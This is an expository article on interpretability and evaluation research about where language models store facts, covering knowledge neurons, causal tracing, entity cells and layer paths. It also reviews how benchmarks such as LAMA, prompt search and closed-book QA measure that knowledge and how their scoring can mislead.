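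Dai and colleagues avoided that problem by testing on web text. They collected passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer, and hid the answer. The fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on these passages, against 0.019 on passages chosen only because they mentioned the subject. For example, the neurons for Ireland's capital responded strongly to text that described a city, with its name hidden, as the capital of Ireland, but weakly to text about visiting a city in Ireland, also with its name hidden. The neurons therefore respond to something more specific than the subject or the answer.

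A fact's knowledge neurons still fall well short of a full record of it. When they were set to zero, BERT kept about 71% of the answer's original probability on average, so much of what supports the answer must be elsewhere. Two facts with the same relation also shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average. A shared neuron might represent the relation, or favour a type of answer such as cities, without distinguishing Dublin from Paris. Dai and colleagues tested only single-word answers and left the interactions between neurons largely unexplored.

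*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) raises the more basic objection that a neuron can influence whether a model expresses a fact even if the neuron contains no knowledge of it.

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), a small, single-author preprint, reports a result that seems to fit this objection. It examines the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters, and tests knowledge neurons on just 20 prompts. Balogh took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each prompt. Eight neurons appeared in at least 16 of the 20 lists, although the prompts asked for answers as different as "Berlin" and "Jupiter". Zeroing a prompt's 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. The probability rose for 17 prompts, barely changed for two and fell for one.

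Balogh argues that these neurons push the model towards common function words such as "the", so removing them lets through a factual signal that has already arrived through attention. In a separate test on 160 factual prompts, the contributions of most of the layer's other neurons put the right token in the top ten for only 18 prompts, and for none of the 15 about capitals. This suggests that the last layer mostly adjusts an answer from earlier parts of the network.

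The result is suggestive, but it doesn't overturn the findings for BERT. Balogh studied one layer of a different kind of model, and says it remains open whether the neurons in BERT store facts. Dai and colleagues selected neurons much more strictly, keeping about four that recurred across wordings of the same fact rather than the top 20 for a single prompt. The result is also puzzling because, by the formula above, switching off any one high-scoring neuron should make the right answer less likely. If switching off all 20 makes it more likely, either the neurons interact strongly or the replication calculated the scores differently.

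### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues developed *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. They disturb the subject's tokens in a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", so that the model no longer predicts "Paris". Then they restore the original activations at one position and layer at a time and measure how much of the prediction returns.

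The result is a map of the positions and layers whose activations do most to restore the answer. Work in this tradition came to focus on the MLP layers in the middle of the network, whereas Geva and colleagues also found an important role for lower ones. They used attention knockout to look for places where the information has to move, rather than places where it is present, as in causal tracing.

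A researcher who wants to change a fact in one layer needs the trace to point to that layer reliably. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, which introduces software for exploring such methods, tried three wordings that all lead to "Paris" in the 48-layer GPT-2:

| Prompt | Layer picked by causal tracing |
|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
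| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

If the network kept the fact in a single layer, and the trace found that layer, rewording the prompt shouldn't change the result. But two differently worded prompts about the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, traced to layers 18 and 14. "Seattle" was already among the ten highest-scoring tokens at layers 3 and 2. Benz and colleagues suspect this was because both prompts ended in the word "downtown", since "Seattle" no longer appeared that early when they moved the word to the start of the sentence. The words around a subject can therefore supply part of the answer, and the traced layer may reflect how the model combines these clues.

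These are case studies of a few facts, and Benz and colleagues say the variation needs further study. They also found that the results tended to fall in a similar region of the network. If restoring any of several neighbouring layers works almost equally well, a small change in wording can shift the largest effect by a few layers without much else changing. The examples are therefore stronger evidence against treating the layer with the largest effect as the fact's location than against the idea that some regions matter more than others. The traced layer is also a poor guide to where an edit to the weights will work best.

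Even with better measurements, causal tracing would still not show which weights supplied a fact, because it restores activations. Restoring the activations at layer 16 can bring back "Paris" even if the weights that supplied it are in layer 5.

### One neuron for one entity

A neuron might represent a person or place and give access to many facts about it. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for such neurons, which they call *entity cells*. The title refers to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds specifically to one's grandmother.

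They started with 200 well-known entities and prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name, they measured how far each MLP neuron's activation departed from its usual level on generic prompts. If $z$ is this departure in standard deviations, the neuron's score is

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

with both taken over the prompts about that entity. A high score means that the neuron departs strongly from its usual level and does so consistently, whatever the prompt asks about. The top-scoring neuron is the candidate cell. In Qwen2.5-7B, a 28-layer model, 99% of the candidates were in the first six layers, although the search covered all of them.

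They then changed the candidates' activations. The candidate for Obama is neuron 10,941 in layer 2. When they multiplied its activation by −3, a normalised measure of the model's recall about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while the same measure for Trump stayed at 0.996. Across all 200 entities, 131 candidates passed a test for this kind of selective loss. Multiplying by −3 is harsher than ordinary ablation because it reverses the neuron's normal output and triples its size. A model might fail under this intervention even if it could cope without the neuron's signal.

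The researchers also tried to make the model recall an entity that the prompt didn't name. They replaced the name in a question with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", gave X a vector averaged over many entities, and then activated the missing entity's cell. They scored 109 questions for which the model, given the real name, had the first token of a correct answer among its top five predictions. With the right cell active, the top five included such a token for 63.3% of these questions. With another entity's cell, or with the average vector alone, the figure was 1.8%. One neuron was enough for 41 of the 79 entities, and activating five neurons added only one more.

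This is the most striking evidence that a single neuron can matter for recall. However, the researchers chose the activation strength separately for each entity, from a range that went up to 200 times the normal difference, and they acknowledge that this may make the result look better than a fixed strength would. The neurons do seem to represent more than a string of letters. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron. "FBI" and its full form also shared a neuron, as did the name of Paris in several scripts.

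Yona and colleagues interpret the cells as access points to facts that distributed circuits provide. In their view, the Obama cell identifies Obama as the subject of the prompt, and later layers then supply his wife's name. But the neuron's value vector could itself encode several facts about Obama, as the learned embeddings do in the geometric account of storage. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because activating the neuron could make the model produce the fact in either case.

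The results did not carry over well to other model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, 40 candidates passed the suppression test but only 5 of those passed the activation test, and the numbers for Mistral-7B were the same. The rate was higher in OLMo-7B, at 23 of 37, but suppression also affected recall about the comparison entity. All the entities were famous, so the method might fail for people whom the training text rarely mentions.

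The clearest single MLP neurons appeared in a Qwen model, although *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* places facts in Qwen mainly in attention. Both findings could hold if an MLP neuron identifies the entity and attention weights supply many of its attributes, but neither experiment tests this.

### Paths through several layers

Hochman and colleagues asked which layers must process the subject before the model can give the right answer. They studied Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). For each model, they selected 2,000 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly with a single token, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German".

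They first found the layer after which the model no longer needs to process the name. They copied the vectors at the tokens of "Angela Merkel" after a given layer into the same positions in all later layers, so that those layers could not change them. The earliest layer at which the model still answered "German" marks the end of the path. Counting from layer 0, this layer averaged 4.61 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen.

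To find out which earlier layers were necessary, the researchers used a second prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", whose answer is "English". The replacement name must be of the same type and have the same number of tokens. They then patched the original run so that only a chosen set of layers could process Merkel's vectors. The first layer in the set received Merkel's original embeddings, and each later one received the output of the previous layer in the set. The skipped layers in between received activations from the Gates run. If the model still answers "German", it doesn't need Merkel's information in the skipped layers.

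The search skips as far ahead as it can at each step. In the researchers' example, jumping from the embeddings to layer 5 changes the model's answer from "German" to "English", but jumping to layer 4 preserves "German". The search therefore goes to layer 4, then jumps to layer 8, and continues until the representation of Merkel is enough to produce the answer. Hochman and colleagues call the result a *minimal path* because no layer can be removed from it, though a different path may be shorter.

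They then searched again for an alternative path further up the network, this time without requiring the path to end by the layer found in the first step.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length of main path, including the embeddings | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Mean number of layers skipped | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
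| Mean length of alternative path, including the embeddings | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Mean last layer of alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The path lengths count the embeddings as a step, so the average main path uses about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen. For most facts, then, the model needs several layers to process the subject, but only a small part of the network. In Llama, two-thirds of the main paths are an unbroken run of layers from the start, so "non-contiguous" in the paper's title fits Qwen better.

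Two checks support the procedure. When the researchers overwrote Merkel's vectors with Gates's at the end of the main path and above, the model stopped giving the right answer in more than 99% of cases. They also repeated the search with Merkel's own most recent vectors in place of the activations from the Gates run, in case the conflicting information had distorted the search. The main paths hardly changed, averaging 5.88 steps instead of 5.91 in Llama. The alternative paths kept a similar length but ended later, on average at layer 17.73 instead of 13.93 in Llama, so their depth depends partly on the method.

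The vector at the end of the path often isn't enough to recover the answer. In another test, the researchers passed it to all later layers but gave every earlier layer the activations for Gates. Llama then recovered the right answer in 55.5% of cases and Qwen in 44%. The other cases also required information from earlier steps. Some of that information probably reaches other positions through attention before the path is complete, because about half of Llama's main paths had at least one layer that needed to pass information from the name to later tokens.

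Hochman and colleagues produced the alternative paths by intervening, and they say it is unclear whether a model uses these deeper layers to process the subject in a normal run. The ability to do so might be a leftover from training. But their search tried only one sequence of jumps for each kind of path, so it probably missed others. The percentages are a lower bound on how often an intervention can reveal a second path, and weak evidence of how often a model takes one in a normal run.

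### Three meanings of "distributed"

Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store knowledge in a distributed way across multiple layers. "Distributed" can mean that one fact depends on many layers, that one weight helps store many facts, or that a model can recall the same fact through several pathways. A network could have any one of these properties without the others.

The best-supported claim is that recalling one fact depends on many layers. But a layer may be necessary for recall without storing part of the fact. Hochman and colleagues allow that a layer on the path may extract information from the weights, prepare the vector for extraction, or convert the extracted information into a usable form. For example, one layer might combine "Angela" with "Merkel", another might supply "German", and a third might make it readable for attention. The fact would then be stored in only one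 layer, but removing any of the three would prevent recall. Their method treats each layer as a unit, so it can't separate these roles or assign them to particular weights.

There is direct evidence that one weight can serve many related facts. Some of the attention heads that Geva and colleagues examined encode hundreds of links between subjects and attributes. An entity cell affects many facts about one entity, and some entities in the list that Yona and colleagues published share a cell, such as Japan and the Empire of Japan, or Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. Superposition implies that unrelated facts share weights too. Theory and small trained models support this, but the experiments on knowledge neurons and entity cells were not good tests of it because they looked for neurons specific to a fact or an entity. Dai and colleagues found that facts with different relations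 shared only 0.09 knowledge neurons on average, but that count excludes neurons that contributed less to the answer, which could overlap much more.

The amount of sharing may also differ between models. If training makes weights more specialised, each weight would serve a narrower group of facts, and facts would be easier to localise. Yona and colleagues compared several models and found no steady increase in specialisation at the level of single neurons. Evidence for entity cells was weaker in Qwen3-8B than in the older Qwen2.5-7B, and weaker still in most of the other model families. Further training of Qwen2.5-7B to follow instructions left the top neuron unchanged for 190 of the 200 entities, so the arrangement can be quite stable within one model. Groups of neurons could still become more specialised without one neuron becoming dominant for each entity, and a specialised group can hold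 many facts about the same topic.

There is good evidence that interventions can elicit redundant routes. Hochman and colleagues joined the beginning of the main path to the end of the alternative one and still got the right answer for about a third of the prompts. Such routes could be one reason ablation sometimes makes an important layer look dispensable.

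## Which tasks stand in for reading the weights, and what can mislead them?

Researchers usually find out what a language model knows by giving it a task and marking the result. The task is called a *proxy task* because its result stands in for a direct reading of the weights. The weights produce an answer only when the model receives an input, so every score depends on what the weights hold, how the query is worded and what the marking rule accepts. If a model is marked wrong on a question whose answer is Paris, the fact may be missing from its weights, the prompt may have been unclear, or the model may have written "the city of Paris" when the rule accepted only "Paris".

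Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) give the usual argument for proxies in *SoK*, a survey of what language models memorise. Whatever a model has learned from its training data must be somewhere in its weights, so one could define its knowledge as everything the weights contain. Applying that definition would require working out everything the model has learned, which they consider infeasible. Researchers therefore count only what they can extract by known methods. This underestimates what the weights contain, since someone may later find a better method.

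The argument shows that no general method for reading facts off the weights exists yet, but it does not rule one out. Anyone can inspect the weights of an openly published model, and Geva and colleagues read some facts directly from the weights of attention heads. But they already knew which subject and answer to look for, and a general method would have to list facts without such hints.

Even a general method for reading facts from a transformer's weights would probably involve something like a query, as reading the two-by-two matrix of capitals did. It could skip the English sentence, avoiding the problem of wording, but it would still need some representation of France and a threshold for how strong an association must be to count as a stored fact.

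Proxy tasks can also overestimate what a model has memorised. Suppose the training text says that Ann is a student of Bob and that Bob is a professor at a certain university. As Hartmann and colleagues point out, a capable model could then name Ann's university without having read where she studies. One control is to train a second model on the same data without the fact. If the second model also gets the answer right, the first one's success is weak evidence that it memorised the fact. This control requires several training runs and access to the training data, so it is rarely practical for large models. Most other controls are easier to run, and each targets one kind of error.

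### One fact in five formats

The triple (France, capital, Paris) can become a test item in at least five ways.

| Format | Prompt | Correct if | Chance of a blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence completion | "The capital of France is" | "Paris" is the most probable next token | 1 in 50,000, for a vocabulary of that size |
| Cloze | "___ is the capital of France." | "Paris" is the most probable word for the blank | 1 in 21,000, for a list of that size |
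| Closed-book question | "What is the capital of France?" | The reply matches an accepted answer | Close to zero |
| Multiple choice | The same question, with Paris, Lyon, Marseille and Nice as options | The model picks Paris | 1 in 4 |
| True or false | "Paris is the capital of France. True or false?" | The model answers "true" | 1 in 2 |

Sentence completion tests a model on the task it was trained for, predicting the next word. If the model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", this shows only that "Paris" is the most probable continuation of that particular sentence. A different completion is little evidence that the model lacks the fact, because the most probable next word might be "one", as in "one of the most visited cities in the world".

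A cloze task removes much of this freedom, since the words after the blank also limit what fits. It suits models such as BERT, which use the text on both sides. A correct answer shows that the model links Paris to this sentence about France, but not that it would do so if the sentence were worded differently. *Give Me the Facts!*, a survey of such tests by Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023), describes a further restriction called *typed querying*, which lets the model choose only among answers of the right type. If the candidates are about 200 national capitals, a random guess is right once in 200 tries instead of once in 21,000.

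A closed-book question requires a model to interpret the question and write an answer without documents or search. A correct answer is hard to guess, and this proxy task is the closest to what users want from a model. A wrong answer is harder to interpret than a correct one, because the model may have stored the fact but be bad at answering questions.

A multiple-choice question includes the right answer in the prompt. A success shows only that the model ranks that answer above the wrong ones, so the result depends on how plausible the wrong ones are. The experimenter can score the letter the model picks or compare the probabilities it assigns to each option's wording. Hartmann and colleagues consider this format mostly suited to estimating a model's overall knowledge, rather than its knowledge of one fact.

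In a true-or-false test, a model that says "true" to everything will get "Paris is the capital of France" right. The usual remedy is to add a false statement, such as "Lyon is the capital of France", and give credit only if the model judges both correctly. A model that always says "true" then scores zero, and one that answers at random scores 25%. Some researchers instead compare the probabilities a model assigns to a statement and its negation. A model can also pass in one format and fail in another, so its score depends on the format as well as the model.

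### Correcting for lucky guesses

If we know how often guesses succeed, we can estimate how many correct answers were lucky. Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the facts in a multiple-choice test and picks at random among $m$ options for the rest. Its expected share of right answers is

$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{m}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{p - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}.$$

Suppose a model gets 140 questions right, or 70%, on a test of 200 questions with four options each. The formula gives $k = (0.70 - 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60$. The model would have answered 120 questions from knowledge and guessed on the other 80, getting 20 right by luck.

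This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the model guesses at random among all four options. If it can always rule out two of them, for example because they are not cities, its guesses succeed half the time. The estimate is then $(0.70 - 0.50)/0.50 = 0.40$, or 80 facts instead of 120. The formula also corrects only the total. It doesn't identify which of the 140 correct answers were guesses, so it can't be used to confirm that the model knows any particular fact.

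Guessing can still inflate scores on open-format tests. A random word is almost never right, but models favour common answers of the right type, and on some tests that is enough to score well.

### LAMA's fill-in-the-blank test

Most of the general-knowledge datasets that Youssef and colleagues list use cloze prompts, and the best known is LAMA. In LAMA, Petroni and colleagues count a model as knowing a fact if it can fill in the missing object in a sentence that expresses the fact. The largest part of the test contains 34,039 triples from Wikidata, a public database, covering 41 relations with at most 1,000 triples each. They wrote one sentence per relation, such as "[subject] was born in ___", and used it for every subject.

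The test allows only single-token answers, because producing longer ones involves extra settings that could affect the score. Every model ranks the same list of about 21,000 tokens, since a longer list would give a model more chances to go wrong. The main score is the percentage of facts for which the model ranks the right token first.

The larger version of BERT scored 32.3% on these triples without access to any documents. An existing information-extraction program scored only slightly higher, 33.8%, when the researchers gave it sentences that stated the facts and generous help in matching names. BERT's accuracy varied widely between relations. It scored 74.5% on the two relations that link countries or regions with their capitals, but in a separate set of facts about people it got only 1.4% of birth dates right.

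A third comparison is to always give the most common answer for each relation, regardless of the subject, which scores 22.0%. If we treat this as the success rate of a guess and apply the formula above, BERT's overall score falls from 32.3% to about 13%. This correction is rough and probably harsh, because the most common answers come from the test itself, which BERT never saw. Capitals are a good test because each answer is usually right for only one subject. The same strategy scores only 1.8% on them, so the correction leaves BERT's score at about 74%.

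Petroni and colleagues noted that BERT could have picked up which names occur together without "understanding" the sentences that link them. They also argued that the test score was a *lower bound* on the knowledge BERT contained. For some relations, they found sentences that worked better than the ones they had chosen. Similarly, a database that stores a relation as "works-for" returns nothing for the query "is-working-for", even though it contains the fact.

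### The search for better prompts

If a handwritten prompt gives only a lower bound on what a model knows, a better prompt should raise it. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, generated alternative prompts in two ways. They searched Wikipedia for sentences that mentioned both the subject and the object of a known fact, and kept the words that connected them. They also translated existing prompts into German and back to get paraphrases. They then selected or weighted the prompts using a set of facts that did not overlap with LAMA.

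Small changes in wording had large effects on accuracy. Replacing "plays in ___ position" with "plays at ___ position" raised accuracy on that relation by 23.2 percentage points. For religion, replacing "is affiliated with the ___ religion" with "who converted to ___" raised it by 60 points.

| Accuracy on LAMA (%) | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompts | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| Best single prompt per relation | 34.1 | 39.4 |
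| Weighted combination of prompts | 39.6 | 43.9 |
| At least one prompt succeeds | 52.6 | 56.1 |

The last row gives credit if any of dozens of prompts leads to the right answer, so a model that guesses has dozens of chances to be right. A stricter test would require success with every wording. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) uses both standards in its WikiProfile benchmark. It treats one success in a suitable context as evidence that a model encodes a fact, but counts the fact as known only if the model succeeds across phrasings. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) also finds, using its own set of varied prompts, that models hold more facts than the best single template reveals.

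*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) dropped the requirement that a prompt be readable. Its program puts five or seven "trigger" tokens between the subject and the blank, then improves them step by step. It uses the gradient of the right answer's log-probability to estimate which tokens would help most in each slot, runs the model with the most promising candidates, and keeps the best. For the position an athlete plays, it produced "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive". These prompts raised BERT-base's score on LAMA to 43.3%, and Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier tests had suggested.

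Shin and colleagues also found that RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, scored 40.0% on a set of facts where BERT scored 45.2%. They pointed out that this doesn't mean RoBERTa stores less knowledge, since each score is only a lower bound and a better prompt might exist for RoBERTa. If so, such scores cannot reliably rank models by how much knowledge they store.

### Right answers without the fact

A score is a lower bound on the number of facts a model stores only if the model needs those facts to answer correctly. Researchers soon found that BERT could often answer correctly without having stored the relevant fact.

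The subject's name can distort the results of these tasks by giving clues to the answer. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze observed in 2019 that BERT tends to predict Rome as the birthplace of people with Italian-sounding names. Petroni and colleagues published an example that fits this pattern. BERT-large ranked Rome first as the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, with Florence, the right answer, a close second. Its next three choices were also Italian cities. Other names contain the whole answer, as when a model is asked who manufactured the BMW E9.

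To control for this, Poerner and colleagues removed facts from LAMA whose answers could be guessed from a name, about a fifth of the total. On the remaining facts, BERT-base's accuracy with handwritten prompts falls from 31.1% to 21.8%, slightly below the 23.8% achieved by always giving each relation's most common answer. BERT could still know many of these facts, because that strategy scores well on a few relations where one answer dominates and almost nothing on others. The filter also removes facts that a model may really know, such as who makes the BMW E9, because a test cannot separate that knowledge from a guess based on the name.

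The prompt can also supply the answer without the subject. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested this on BERT-large by hiding the subject, so that the model had to complete "___ was born in ___". For more than half of the relations, the answers it favoured without a subject correlated at above 0.6 with those it gave with one.

They then built a second dataset, WIKI-UNI, which has the same 41 relations but makes every answer to a relation equally common. If BERT mostly retrieved facts, its predictions should have spread out to match. In LAMA, the five most common right answers cover 48% of the facts in an average relation, and BERT's five most common predictions covered 58%. In WIKI-UNI, the five most common right answers cover only 8%, but BERT's five most common predictions still covered 52%. Its accuracy dropped from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI.

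Cao and colleagues concluded that BERT scored well mainly because the answers it tended to give to certain prompts happened to match those in the dataset. Their best examples are prompts about a different fact from the one being tested. For where someone worked, "was born in ___" scored 40.3%, while "used to work in ___" scored 11.0%. For citizenship, "returned to ___" raised the score from zero to 43.6%.

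This is strong evidence against taking LAMA scores at face value, but weaker evidence that BERT holds few facts. Even on WIKI-UNI, BERT's accuracy was about ten times what repeating a single answer would achieve, so its answers depend on the subject of the question. Part of the drop may come from harder questions, because a dataset in which all answers are equally common contains more obscure answers.

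A researcher can also control for guessing without building a new dataset. Jiang and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for each distinct answer and averaged the results, so "French" counts once among the native languages, even though it is the answer for more than half of the people. This lowers the score for always giving the most common answer from 22.0% to 2.2%, but lowers the score of BERT-large with handwritten prompts only from 32.3% to 25.7%. The smaller drop suggests that BERT's score doesn't come mainly from guessing the most common answer.

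Hartmann and colleagues describe a control for individual facts that compares the answer's probability given both subject and relation with its probability given only one of them. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80 after "The capital of France is" and 0.04 when the experimenter hides "France". Including the subject makes the answer 20 times as probable, which would not happen if the model favoured Paris regardless of the subject.

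### Prompts that learn the answers

Prompt search has a further problem. It uses known facts to find a prompt, and the prompt can pass on what the search learned from them, even when those facts seem as unrelated to the test as Dante's birthplace is to John Donne's. Shin and colleagues tried to prevent this by banning proper nouns and any token that was an answer in their training facts. They also searched with facts that did not overlap with the test.

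Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed that it can help. They gave the training facts to a simple classifier that uses no language model and only counts which words in a subject's name go with which answers. It got 24.6% of LAMA right overall and 62.0% on manufacturers. It learned, for instance, that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

They then checked whether prompts can exploit such patterns. Their method, OptiPrompt, searches over arbitrary vectors instead of real tokens, and raised BERT-base's score to 48.6%. To see how much of this score came from what BERT had learned, they ran the search on copies with random weights, which hold no facts. OptiPrompt still found prompts that produced some right answers, mostly by making the network predict the most common answer. AutoPrompt found no such prompts when all the weights were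 random, but found some when only the token embeddings were random.

AutoPrompt had exploited the same pattern on the real BERT, despite the ban on proper nouns. Its prompt for the position a person held, "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", made BERT answer "bishop" for every subject in the test. Shin and colleagues had preferred prompts to probing classifiers partly because a classifier has its own trained parameters and can produce false positives, but a searched prompt can produce them too.

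Zhong and colleagues separated the two effects by splitting LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact counted as easy if it could be predicted by the simple classifier, or by a BERT that started with random weights or random embeddings and was trained on the same facts.

| BERT-base accuracy (%) | Easy (10,546) | Hard (23,493) | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompts | 41.5 | 24.3 | 31.1 |
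| Prompts from Jiang and colleagues | 47.0 | 25.6 | 34.1 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 | 42.2 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 | 48.6 |

AutoPrompt beats the handwritten prompts by 26.7 points on easy facts but by only 2.4 points on hard ones. So most of the extra knowledge it appears to find consists of facts that a model could have predicted from the search data. OptiPrompt gains 8.7 points on hard facts, which is better evidence that a good prompt brings out facts that a poor one misses. But the split between easy and hard facts doesn't show whether BERT stored a particular fact. BERT may have stored many of the easy facts too, and some of the hard ones may follow patterns that these classifiers missed.

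The results for capitals are consistent with this. The search data contain almost no pattern to exploit, and the simple classifier scores 0.3%. The handwritten prompts do best, at 68.0%, against 58.0% for AutoPrompt and 60.7% for the version of OptiPrompt that does best on capitals. Zhong and colleagues suggest another reason, that very few prompts work well for capitals and a search has trouble finding them.

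### Closed-book questions

Cloze tests with one-token answers leave out most of what people ask about. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) instead used ordinary questions from web searches and quiz websites. They took T5, a family of transformers Google had trained to fill in missing stretches of text, and trained it further on question-answer pairs. At test time, they gave the model only the question.

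| T5 model | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 25.9% | 27.9% | 29.1% |
| 770 million | 28.5% | 30.6% | 35.9% |
| 3 billion | 30.4% | 33.6% | 43.4% |
| 11 billion | 32.6% | 37.2% | 50.1% |
| 11 billion, with extra training on names and dates | 34.8% | 40.8% | 60.5% |

Larger models did better on all three datasets. The model in the last row trained for another 100,000 steps on filling in missing names and dates in Wikipedia sentences, which raised its TriviaQA score by about ten points. The higher score doesn't show whether the extra training added facts to the weights or made existing ones easier to produce.

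The training on questions raises a similar doubt. Youssef and colleagues warn that the training questions may overlap with the test questions, in which case the model can repeat an answer it has just learned. Accuracy in the experiments by Roberts and colleagues usually levelled off after a few hundred of the 20,000 training steps, which suggests that the model was mostly learning how to answer. But the safest control is to remove overlapping questions. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) examined BART, another transformer, and found that it had difficulty both remembering details and answering questions about them afterwards, so a wrong answer to a closed-book question can come from either problem.

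### Errors in the marking

Marking rules can reject correct answers. LAMA accepts only one token as correct for each prompt, which affects some of the examples that Petroni and colleagues published. BERT-large's first choice for "English bulldog is a subclass of ___" was "dogs", but the accepted answer was "dog". It also gave an Australian politician's party as "Labour", but the accepted answer was "Labor". Under the main score, both facts count as missing from BERT.

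Longer answers leave more room for such errors. Roberts and colleagues used *exact match*, which ignores capital letters, punctuation and articles but otherwise requires the model's answer to be identical to one in the key. They checked 150 answers to Natural Questions that this rule had marked wrong and found that only 93 (62%) were actually wrong.

In 20 cases the model had phrased a correct answer differently, such as by giving an actress's full name instead of the name she is known by. In another 20 the answer key was incomplete. For example, it listed only "Florida" as the place where the United States launches space shuttles, so the name of a launch pad at the Kennedy Space Center counted as wrong. The remaining 17 questions, such as who the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland is, had no definite answer without a date or other context. After correcting for these cases, Roberts and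 colleagues put the accuracy at 57.8%, compared with around 35% for their largest models under exact match. The correction could only raise the score, because they did not look for wrong answers among those that exact match had accepted.

Many newer benchmarks have another language model compare the reply with the answer key. This should solve most problems of phrasing, but a grader that relies on an incomplete key can still reject a correct answer, and it may accept a wrong one that sounds close. Suppose a grader rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 3% of wrong ones. These errors would lower the score of a model that is right 60% of the time to 58.2%, and raise the score of one that is right 10% of the time to 12.2%. To estimate the error rates, people have to regrade random samples of both accepted and rejected answers.

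### How benchmarks count "I don't know"

LAMA always takes the most probable token as the model's answer, so a model cannot decline to answer. Current chat models can decline, and benchmarks differ in how they score this. SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions from Google DeepMind, uses as its main score the harmonic mean of two percentages, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and the share of its attempted answers that are correct. This mean is low if either percentage is low. AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero when the model declines, then reports the result on a scale from −100 to 100. Either score is evidence about the weights only if the model answers without search tools.

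Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. In a cautious setting it answers 60, gets 50 of those right, and declines the other 40. In a bold setting it also guesses on those 40 and gets 10 of them right.

| Setting | Right | Wrong | Declined | Plain accuracy | Harmonic mean | Points for right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50% | 62.5% | 40 |
| Bold | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60.0% | 20 |

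The bold setting scores higher on plain accuracy, while the cautious one scores slightly higher on the harmonic mean and much higher on the points system. Yet the weights could be identical in both settings, since an instruction in the prompt may be enough to change how readily a model guesses.

The rules also reward guessing at different levels of confidence. Under the points system, a guess pays off on average only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a model gets $c$ of $N$ questions right and attempts $A$ of them, the harmonic mean works out as

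$$F = \frac{2c}{N + A}.$$

Answering one more question adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, twice the chance of being correct to the numerator. It therefore raises the score if that chance is above $F/2$, or about 31% for the cautious setting. A model that is 40% likely to be right about a particular capital should answer under this rule but decline under the other.

In the bold setting, 10 of the 40 extra guesses were right. The model may have held those ten facts too weakly to be confident, or it may have guessed them from names and common answers. The cautious score leaves them out, and the bold score counts them the same as the other 50, which matters when using either score to estimate what the weights hold.

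## Does a model know the same fact whichever way it is asked?

A language model can answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another, or pass a fill-in-the-blank test and fail a multiple-choice question about the same fact. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-training Language Models with Deterministic Factual Knowledge*, give an example about the film *War Horse*. A model correctly completed "War Horse is an American war film directed by ___" with "Steven Spielberg". But it completed "The director of the American war film War Horse is ___" with "Keanu Reeves", and when the blank came at the start of the sentence, it chose "Christopher Nolan". So a researcher's conclusion about whether the model knows the fact would depend on the wording they tried.

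### Agreement between wordings

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test called ParaRel to measure how often this happens. It has 328 sentence patterns for 38 of LAMA's relations, or about nine per relation. For example, the correct answer to both "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___" is the network that first showed the television series. ParaRel uses typed querying, so the model can't fill the blank with "television".

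*Consistency* is the share of pairs of wordings for which a model gives the same answer, whether or not the answer is right. A fact with $n$ wordings has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Suppose a model is asked for France's capital in nine wordings and answers "Paris" to six and "Lyon" to three. Of the 36 pairs, 15 agree on Paris and 3 agree on Lyon, so consistency is 50%. If only one of the nine answers differed from the rest, consistency would be 78%. The score therefore drops faster than the share of wordings that get the most common answer.

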